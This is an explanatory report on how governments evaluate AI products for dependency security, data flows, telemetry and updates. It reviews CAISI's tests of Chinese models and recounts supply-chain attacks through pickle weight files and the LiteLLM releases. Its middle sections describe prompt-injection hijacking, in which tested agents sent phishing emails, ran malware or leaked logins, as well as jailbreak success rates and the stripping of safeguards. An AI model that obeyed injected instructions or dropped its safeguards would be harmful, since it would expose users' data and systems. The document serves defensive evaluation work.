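# Government evaluation of advanced AI models for dependency security, data flows, updates and telemetry

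## What there is to evaluate besides a model's capabilities

Several governments run bodies that test advanced AI models and report on the risks they find. Most of these tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, especially what harm it could help cause, such as finding flaws in other people's software or giving advice on weapons. A ministry considering an AI product has other concerns, which capability tests ordinarily don't cover. One is dependency security, since outsiders wrote much of the software inside the product. Another is data flows, since what staff type may travel to a server abroad. The product may also send its maker reports on how staff use it, which is called telemetry. Finally, the maker may use the product's update mechanism to replace it next week with a version that nobody in the ministry has examined.

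The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) recorded a narrow use of "evaluation", for tests of the model and its outputs, and a broader one that also includes tests of the deployed model and its effects on users or society. Neither use quite covers dependency security, data flows, updates and telemetry. These concern how a product is built and connected, and an evaluator learns about them mostly by inspecting the product, since questioning the model reveals little.

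### The model and the system around it

A present-day AI model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them. Training sets their values. A program runs the model on a great many examples, measures how far its output falls short, and nudges the numbers so that the error shrinks. When someone later types a request, other software turns the text into numbers, puts them through a long series of calculations with the weights, and turns the result back into text. The weights are a file. They cannot open a network connection any more than a table of tide times can, and they do nothing until a program loads them. (A download may hold scripts and settings besides the numbers, and those are software like any other.)

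The system includes everything around the model's weights (the numbers set by training): the program that runs them, the standing instructions that the maker adds to each request, the filters, the tools the model can call, the servers and the screen the user sees. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 academic papers, selected from 896, and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. It finds that existing definitions often leave the boundary between model and system unclear. It proposes that a model is its weights plus its architecture, meaning the arrangement of calculations that use the weights, and that a system is a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act makes a similar distinction, stating that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become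 a system.

Courts and regulators have already had to decide whether they were dealing with a model or the system built around it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case over AlienChat, a chat application that produced obscene material. The court convicted the application's developers and did not blame the maker of the underlying model, because components the developers had added caused the model to produce the material. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model, then lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. This changed the system, but the disputed data may have stayed in the model's weights. Clearview AI, a US face recognition company, used the distinction in its own defence, arguing that its matching algorithm was neutral and separate from its database of faces. The company still operates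 in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mostly because of differences in privacy law.

### How a model reaches its user

How a model is delivered determines who has the machine that runs its weights, and therefore much of what an evaluator can see.

Anyone may download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Meta, Microsoft and other companies also signed, praises such models for giving customers control of their data. It also concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. Because many of the signatories make or sell open-weight models, the letter is more reliable on these drawbacks than on the benefits.

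A second company, usually a cloud provider that charges for access, may instead host the weights. This does not always keep a customer's requests from the developer. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, offers them through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, a documentation page for its coding assistant Claude Code, requests made through Microsoft's Foundry service go on to Anthropic's own infrastructure.

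The last route is the developer's own app or its API, an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, points out that an API call transmits background material and often the earlier conversation along with the question, up to 100,000 words at a time for one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A firm that builds an internal coding assistant on such an API sends the developer pieces of its own code with every call.

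### Four criteria in one coding assistant

A coding assistant is a program that reads a software project, answers questions about it and changes the code. Claude Code is a convenient example because its maker publicly documents its dependency security, data flows, updates and telemetry.

A dependency is any component made by others that the system needs, including code libraries, base models and datasets. On one version of Linux, Claude Code needs two standard code libraries and ripgrep, a program for searching text, according to Anthropic's installation guide. Components have components of their own. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) therefore describes a software bill of materials as a nested inventory, in which each part should come with a list of its own parts. For AI, the idea of a dependency has to be slightly broader.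 The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in its list of minimum contents for an AI bill of materials, counts two kinds of relationship: one component may include another, or may largely derive from it. A model made by further training an existing model is a derivative in this sense, even if its name has changed. Dependency security concerns whether these parts are known, come from their stated sources, and are free of known flaws and tampering.

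A data flow is the path of users' content (prompts, files, outputs) from collection to every place where someone processes, stores or shares it. Claude Code runs on the user's machine, but Anthropic states that the tool sends all prompts and model outputs over the network to reach the model. Anthropic's standard retention period is 30 days for commercial customers and five years for consumers who let the company train on their data.

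Telemetry is data that software sends to its maker or a third party about its own use and operation. Claude Code, for example, sends Anthropic data on speed, reliability and patterns of use, which Anthropic says excludes code and file paths. It also sends error reports to Sentry, an outside service.

An update mechanism is any channel through which a system's weights, code, instructions or settings can change after delivery. For example, the standard installation of Claude Code checks for a new version at start-up and periodically afterwards, installs it in the background and switches to it at the next start. Customers can instead use a slower channel that runs about a week behind, set a range of permitted versions, or block updates altogether.

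So the search program is a dependency, the uploaded source code is a data flow, the crash report is telemetry, and next week's version is an update. In practice these categories can overlap, especially data flows and telemetry. When a Claude Code user gives the feedback command, the program sends the whole conversation, including code, through what looks like a channel for complaints. Cline, a competing assistant, usually leaves prompts and code out of its telemetry, but the telemetry can contain both the prompt and the reply when the user reaches a model through Cline's own hosting service. An evaluator has to classify a transmission by its contents, whatever the maker calls the channel, and some transmissions will be both data flows and telemetry.

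Updates affect the other criteria, because a new version can add components, send data to new destinations or send new reports. An inspector's finding about telemetry therefore covers only the version inspected. For example, as of Claude Code version 2.1.126, a company that builds the assistant into its own platform can apply a setting that turns usage metrics on by default for customers of outside cloud providers, for whom they are otherwise off.

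### Who controls what, and who can see it

The table sets the criteria against the delivery routes. "Outsider" means a customer or evaluator without special access to the developer or host.

| | Downloaded weights | Hosting by a third party | Developer's own app or API |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dependencies** | The user chooses the software that runs the model; the developer chose the base model and training data. An outsider can list the software, but seldom the data. | The host chooses the running software, the developer the rest. An outsider sees only what the two disclose. | The developer chooses everything. An outsider can examine an installed app, but not the servers. |
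| **Data flows** | The user controls them, including what an agent's tools may reach. An outsider with access to the user's network can observe them. | The host controls them, and sometimes passes content to the developer. An outsider sees content leave for the host and nothing after that. | The developer controls them. An outsider sees that content leaves, but not who stores or reads it. |
| **Telemetry** | The makers of the running software set the defaults; the user can often switch it off. An outsider can usually observe it. | The host keeps its own records, and the maker of the user's app may collect others. An outsider can observe only those that leave the user's machine. | The developer controls it. An outsider can observe reports from the app, but not records made on the servers. |
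| **Updates** | The user decides. An outsider can check that the weights file is unchanged. | The host decides which version to run. An outsider depends on its notices. | The developer decides. An outsider can see a new version of the app, but not a change on the servers. |

Downloaded weights come out best, and they send no data themselves, but the programs that run them may. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an essay otherwise wary of Chinese models, acknowledges that a model run entirely on American hardware sends no data to China. vLLM, a widely used free program for running models, collects usage data by default. The example in its *Usage Stats Collection* lists the cloud provider, the type and number of processors, the memory and the model's architecture, and no prompts. Users can read the record in a file on their own machine and turn the collection off. Hugging Face's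 *Collection of Usage Statistics* describes similar collection by another such program, which reports when it starts and stops and sends a signal every fifteen minutes in between, but only when it runs inside a container, a sealed-off software environment. None of this collection is sinister, but a government office that assumed its local model sent no data would be wrong until somebody turned the collection off.

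Data can also leave through an agent, a system in which the model's output triggers actions. For example, the model produces text requesting a web page, and the surrounding software fetches the page. If the address contains a passage from a confidential file, the request sends that passage to an outside server, even though the weights have only produced text. An attacker can cause this deliberately by hiding instructions in a document that the model will read, a technique known as prompt injection. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group therefore wants the description of a system's data flow to name the outside services it calls, including web search. The table gives the user of downloaded weights control because the user can block such connections, but this protects the data only if someone thinks to do it.

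The easiest check in the table is for updates to downloaded weights. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the string. If an evaluator publishes the hash of the weights it tested, every user can compare it with the hash of their own copy. The other two routes offer outsiders no check this simple, because the file is on someone else's machine.

Hosting is the least clear area, because two companies can be involved without either taking responsibility. According to Just Security, Microsoft states in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it does not sell directly, and it leaves customers to assess the risk. The same essay describes the licence of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign a separate agreement with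 Moonshot. The company's customers might never see the terms, in which case they could not find out for themselves whether the agreement covers reports on usage.

### Why neither result implies the other

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) observe in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that the same model can underpin many systems with different risk profiles. Claude Code is a small example. A customer who connects it to Anthropic's API sends usage metrics and error reports by default, while one who reaches the same model through Amazon's cloud ordinarily does not. A capability test would not reveal this difference, because both customers use the same model.

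A harmless model can therefore be part of an unsafe system. For example, an assistant might use a small model that could not break into anything, but upload the whole project folder to a badly protected server and install whatever its maker sends. The model would correctly pass a capability test, but the customer's code would still be exposed.

Conversely, at least one existing model appears to have dangerous capabilities but could do well on most of the other measures. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that an American developer tested the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The developer found that the model could build complete cyberattack tools without help, at about the level of an American model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu's model could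 do well on data flows, telemetry and updates, and tolerably on dependencies, if it ran on a computer with no outside connection and its version were frozen. It would still build attack tools for any user, and the committee adds that removing its safeguards takes only a few thousand dollars of computing.

Officials can learn about a model they distrust by running it in a contained environment. Ofonagoro (2026), in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that EU agencies were evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure, and stressed that running a model locally does not remove the need for testing and access controls. Evaluators of data flows will also want to know how well the model resists prompt injection, because one that is easily manipulated this way makes every connection in its system more dangerous.

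### What makes an evaluation a regime

A single inspection, however thorough, doesn't bind anyone. Evaluation becomes a regime when a designated body applies criteria fixed in advance, rules define what counts as evidence, and the result has consequences, such as gaining or losing permission to sell to the government. CAISI and UK AISI, the American and British government bodies that test AI models, provide the testers but not the fixed criteria, evidence rules or consequences.

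Criteria are easier to find than the other parts of an evaluation. The G7 list has entries for a system's components, the flow and use of its data, and the date of its latest update, which nearly covers dependency security, data flows, updates and telemetry. But the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says outright that the elements on its list are not mandatory, so a developer can ignore them without penalty.

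Rules on evidence get less attention and may matter more. Nearly everything above about Claude Code comes from the company that makes it. A lenient regime would accept the company's documentation. A stricter one would record the network traffic to check that the reports contain what the company says they do, and an even stricter one would read the source code and the server logs. The three could reach different verdicts on the same product under the same criteria, so a certificate is hard to interpret unless it states which evidence its issuer accepted.

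One body can write the criteria and another can attach consequences to them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, cannot make its guidelines binding. Just Security gives the example of NIST's SP 800-171, on protecting sensitive government information, which began as guidance and became compulsory for defence contractors once their contracts required it.

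## What government evaluations test now

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has published the most detailed government evaluations of Chinese AI models. Between September 2025 and September 2026 it reported on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), once jointly with UK AISI. It tested what the models can do and how easily someone can misuse or misdirect them. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for all AI, but these evaluations carry the older name.

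### Capability scores

CAISI's basic tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In 2025 it tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model scored highest on almost all of them and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best.

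Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking followed two months later. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes it as the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The improvement varied by test. Both models scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but Kimi scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, another cyber test, compared with 36.7% for V3.1.

Percentages on a dozen different tests are hard to compare over time, so CAISI now combines them with a method from educational testing, item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

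p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's capability and δⱼ the task's difficulty. CAISI looks for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its capability. In the published scores, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), every 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The method assumes that capability is a single quantity. A model that is brilliant at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a middling score, which describes it badly.

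CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two months. The estimates differed because V4 Pro did well on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported and worse on others, including some with unpublished questions. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, which makes it harder to accuse the centre of picking ones that DeepSeek would fail.

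The same pattern appears in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the most detailed of the 2026 reports. The table gives some of the report's scores, in per cent. Mythos Preview is a model that Anthropic at first released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser component) | 21.4 | no score | 40.7 | 57.2 |
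| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; not public) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The Chinese models score nearly as well as the American ones on the science questions, but little more than half as much on PortBench. Public questions can end up in training data and inflate a model's scores on the public tests. That can't be the whole explanation, because the hacking challenges are also public and the gap there is just as wide. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released six months earlier, and on cyber tasks to one released four months earlier. AISI, the British institute, put open-weight models four to seven months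 behind in its own cyber tests.

GLM-5.2 scored well under half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which gives the model a flaw and requires it to build the attack. SecureWorld's *Alert* announced that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, but finding a flaw is only a step towards exploiting it.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16, 2026, got a narrower test. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's own report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the same benchmark. The difference between the two GLM-5.2 scores is larger than the stated error would explain, so the set-ups probably differed. Kimi K3 did not gain the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average.

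The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network has no defenders and there is no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies more to small, badly protected companies than to well-guarded ones.

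CAISI published its latest assessment, of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, on September 17, 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, and their test appears to be the developer's test that the House Homeland Security Committee cited. Japan's AI Safety Institute has also evaluated GLM-5.3 and found its ability to write attack code to be more than twice that of its predecessor, according to the 日本時事新聞 news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

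### Hijacking, jailbreaking and political content

Agent hijacking is a successful prompt injection, in which the agent carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's. CAISI tests for it in a simulated office, where the agent handles invented emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contain attacks. In its 2025 tests, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow the malicious instructions. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away the user's login details.

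GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, picked the most effective for each situation, and never hijacked the model. CAISI then used an automated system that keeps devising new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test is weaker evidence than the first because it covered only one attacker task and one way of delivering the attack.

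CAISI's agent hijacking tests come closest of all its tests to examining data flows, since a hijacked agent can send confidential files to a stranger. They measure whether an attacker can create a new data flow, but they don't cover the flows that the maker designed into the product, such as routine uploads to its own servers.

Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests in 2025, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests even with jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks without openly malicious framing. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either.

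CAISI acknowledges that such results are a lower bound on how easily people can misuse an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can also alter them to remove the refusals. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Zhipu, which makes GLM, so an independent replication would be useful, though the finding agrees with what CAISI saw in GLM-5.2.

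CAISI also measured political content in 2025. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions and compared its answers across languages. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so testing only in English would have missed most of the effect.

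### How CAISI ran the models, and what it left out

According to CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, the centre downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not send requests to the APIs of Zhipu or DeepSeek, or to other companies that host their models, and it warns that tests through those APIs might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. CAISI also had to infer which version of the model Zhipu's customers get. It chose a compressed version of the weights because Zhipu "seems" to serve that one, citing a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access.

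When CAISI runs a model on its own servers, it knows exactly which file it tested, can repeat the test, and doesn't reveal its questions to the developer. But a model running there has no connection to the developer's app, servers, usage reports or update channel. The table shows how far this is true of the five evaluations published between September 2025 and July 2026.

| Evaluation | How the evaluators ran the model | What they examined | Dependencies, data flows, updates or telemetry |
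|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Weights run locally | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaking, political content, adoption | None among the key findings |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Not stated | Capability, political content, adoption | None reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | CAISI ran it on cloud processors | Capability, cost | None reported |
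| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Weights on CAISI's own cloud servers | Capability, hijacking, safeguards | None; the stated scope is capabilities, security and safeguards |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026, with UK AISI) | Host not named | Cyber capability, safeguards | None reported |

The detail about local weights in the DeepSeek evaluation comes from *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). The word "security" in the GLM-5.2 report could mislead a buyer because it refers to resistance to hijacking. A good result doesn't mean anyone has looked for tampered components or unexpected network connections.

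The Kimi K3 assessment is unusual because CAISI and UK AISI published it on July 23, before Moonshot had released the weights. They say that how the model was hosted limited them to a selection of tests. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that the weights came out afterwards, so another party may well have hosted the model. If that party was Moonshot, the agencies sent two governments' test questions to a Chinese developer's servers, a kind of data flow that nobody was evaluating.

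The omissions matter less to someone who downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it offline, but users of Zhipu's own app learn almost nothing from the report about what happens to their data. CAISI's newest guidance also covers only capabilities. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft about measuring uplift, or how much better people perform a task with AI than without it.

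### Early access and the White House accord

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the renamed centre's duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Such cooperation allows deeper capability tests. For example, CAISI measured the abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on versions without the outer layer of safeguards that ordinary customers get.

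CAISI's duties are broader for adversaries' products, where they cover security vulnerabilities and "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". Secret telemetry or a malicious update would clearly count. CAISI could therefore examine a Chinese product against all four criteria without a new mandate. For American products, its clearest route is its general work on security guidelines and voluntary standards.

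In June 2026 an executive order added a voluntary framework under which the government can see leading models up to 30 days before release, and ruled out a licensing requirement. But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) recounts that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. It also reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. The administration has declined to publish information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026), so outsiders can't check whether it covers anything besides capabilities.

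Even a broad version of the framework would suit some criteria better than others. Thirty days before release, a developer could list the model's components and say where it plans to send users' data, but nobody could yet observe real customers' data flows and telemetry. The framework would not cover an update made three months later unless it treated the update as a new model.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 may go further. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor inside a company could in principle read server logs and the record of who changed what, but whether auditors do so depends on those standards. The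 commitments are voluntary, and none of the six companies is Chinese.

According to NIST, CAISI has signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when agencies procure AI through USAi, a federal platform for AI tools. This arrangement may fit the criteria best, because a purchaser chooses a whole service, including its servers and terms, and can ask about them before it pays.

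### Chinese registration and inspection

China's main rules apply to the service the public uses, so they come closer to the four criteria, at least as written. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms. Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, which is a dependency rule. They may not collect unnecessary personal information, or unlawfully keep or share inputs and usage records that identify a user, which covers data flows and some telemetry. During inspections, providers must explain the source, size and labelling of their training data and give technical help.

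The police run a separate scheme for grading and protecting computer systems. Their December 2026 findings on AI services concerned training data and cybersecurity protection. CAISI's assessments of Chinese models cover neither subject.

These inspections are of limited use to a foreign buyer. The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, not to the same company's API abroad or a copy of its weights run by a European ministry. The regulator's public lists of registered services include names and providers but not the evidence behind each approval. The Measures also require output to uphold "core socialist values", so some of the political conformity that CAISI counted against DeepSeek and Moonshot may result from obeying Chinese law.

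### Delays and dropped tests

Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) criticises the limits of American testing of the newest models. CAISI's publication dates lend some support to the complaint about speed. It published its results on Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release, and those on GLM-5.3 after 34. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the public summary for that model, appeared 31 days after release and nine days after CAISI had finished its work. Anyone could have downloaded an open-weight model during these delays.

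The Kimi K3 assessment took only a week, so it included only a small selection of cyber tests, and the overall score depended on a single benchmark. More staff might make it easier to test both quickly and broadly, but adding inspections of components, network traffic and update channels would make it harder.

Others doubt the value of acting early on American models alone. According to SecureWorld, security researcher Niels Provos and Saif Khan, who used to work on export-control policy, argue that restrictions without a plan for comparable open models abroad leave the field to Chinese developers and hamper American defenders. CAISI's results partly support this argument, since the lag they measure is only months. But that still gives defenders time to repair software, which was Anthropic's justification for limiting the release of Mythos Preview.

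CAISI included the political tests in both of its 2025 evaluations but left them out of its later reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It gives no reason in any of the three, and "malign foreign influence" is still among the centre's duties. A ministry that wants a Chinese model to summarise foreign news would find results from the political tests more useful than another mathematics score.

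Public comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees CAISI, will also make it hard for the agency to convince foreign buyers that it is neutral. In the announcement of its 2025 DeepSeek results, he declared that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI's published findings, however, have not always favored American models. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's best model cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks.

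Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, four weeks after the summary on GLM-5.2 appeared. Anyone who moved to the new version that day had no CAISI assessment of it for another five weeks.

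## Dependency security: what a model is built from

Companies usually build AI products mostly from parts made by others. A program loads the model's weights from files, and an inference server such as vLLM then runs the model and answers requests, using many code libraries. The weights often started as another company's base model, whose training data nobody outside that company has examined. An agent also has tools, such as web search or access to a mailbox. An attacker who controls any of these parts can harm the user. CAISI's evaluations cover hardly any of this.

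### Weight files that can run code

Opening a file of model weights can infect a computer, even though weights are only numbers, because some file formats can also carry instructions. For years, developers using PyTorch, the most common software for building models, saved weights with pickle, Python's general method for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, such as "fetch the function with this name" and "call it with these values". These instructions normally call a function that lays out a grid of numbers, but an attacker can make them call one that runs operating system commands. The commands run while the file is still loading, and the model may work perfectly afterwards.

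Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face introduced in 2022, contains no instructions. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists the type, dimensions and position of each block of numbers. The rest of the file is the numbers. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at two bytes each must take up exactly 33,554,432 bytes, so the loading program can reject a file whose sizes don't match. The program never has to call a function that the file names, so an attacker would need to find a bug in it to run code, which isn't necessary with pickle.

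Other formats fall in between. GGUF, which is popular for running models on ordinary computers, stores numbers along with a template that arranges the conversation before the model receives it. Templates are written in a small programming language, and in 2024 a widely used Python program for GGUF files was found to let templates run commands. Since January 2025, PyTorch has by default opened pickle files in a restricted mode that allows only approved functions. In April 2025, its developers disclosed that a specially made file could escape the restrictions in earlier versions.

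A safe weights file can also come with unsafe code. New model designs often need Python files from the same repository, and Hugging Face's loading library runs them if the user switches on an option called "trust_remote_code". An evaluator therefore has to record both the format of the weights and how the product loads them.

Pickle also creates security risks in inference servers. In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported that vLLM and servers from Meta and Nvidia, among others, had unsafely accepted pickled data over network connections. The flaw spread when developers copied the code from one project to another.

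### What scans of public repositories count

Hugging Face checks uploaded files with scanners from several sources. One supplier, Protect AI, announced in April 2025 that it had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models.

The 51,700 figure is not a count of attacks, and most of the flagged files are probably harmless. In Picklescan, a free scanner that Hugging Face also uses, "suspicious" means that a file refers to a function on neither the scanner's list of harmless functions nor its list of dangerous ones, so a researcher's unusual but innocent function will be flagged. JFrog, another security company, said in 2025 that it could dismiss more than 96% of existing scanners' false alarms by working out what the flagged code does. JFrog sells this kind of analysis, so its percentage may be too high.

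Scanners also miss real attacks. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files were damaged partway through. The malicious instructions came before the damage. Python carries out pickle instructions one at a time, so it connected the victim's computer to the attacker's server before it reached the error. The scanner Picklescan first checked whether the file was valid, stopped at the error and reported nothing dangerous. Hugging Face removed the models within a day, and Picklescan's developers fixed it.

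### How attackers poisoned LiteLLM twice

LiteLLM is a free library that lets a program call more than 100 models through one interface. Programmers install it 15 to 20 million times a week, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public index from which Python users download libraries. In 2026 attackers twice put password-stealing code into LiteLLM releases on PyPI. After the first attack, Datadog pointed out that the affected releases belonged to the real project, not to a package with a similar name.

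The March attack began with Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) describes how the group TeamPCP took over a Trivy service account on March 19 and published a malicious version of Trivy. LiteLLM's build process ran Trivy automatically, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the security advisory for the incident, traces the attack to an access token exposed through that use of Trivy.

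On March 24 the attackers released two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they apparently bypassed the official release process and uploaded directly to PyPI, leaving the public source code untouched. The malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, encrypted them and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. In version 1.82.7 it ran only when a program loaded the library, but *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) explains that installing version 1.82.8 was enough.

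A mistake by the attackers exposed the attack. According to *Anatomy of a supply chain attack* (2026), Callum McMahon of FutureSearch was testing a plug-in for the Cursor coding tool when his computer ran out of memory. The plug-in had installed LiteLLM without his asking. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* (2026) attributes the crashes to a bug in the malware, which kept starting new copies of itself.

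PyPI blocked the two versions 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI runs the index and gives a detailed timeline, so its figure is probably more accurate. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM is usually installed about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times in that period. PyPI therefore estimates that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. The rest had pinned theirs, meaning they had specified an exact version. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run package of the software, pinned its components, so it was not affected.

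The second attack came in October, and LiteLLM's release process did not stop it. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, give the company's account:

1. On May 27 someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. The company removed the file but forgot to revoke the key.
2. On October 10 the attacker used the key to enter the platform and took an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, where it keeps its code. The token gave control of every repository and had already passed two-factor authentication.
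3. With that access, the attacker stole the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. This needed an approval that the attacker could not get, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.
5. A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in the company's office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster, and any two engineers would do. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

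Version 1.107.0 appeared at about 11:40 UTC on October 21. LiteLLM noticed it shortly before 13:00, and the PyPI release was frozen by 13:23. Copies remained in LiteLLM's container registry until 14:20. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's estimate of 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon credentials. Criminals use such credentials to run models at the victim's expense.

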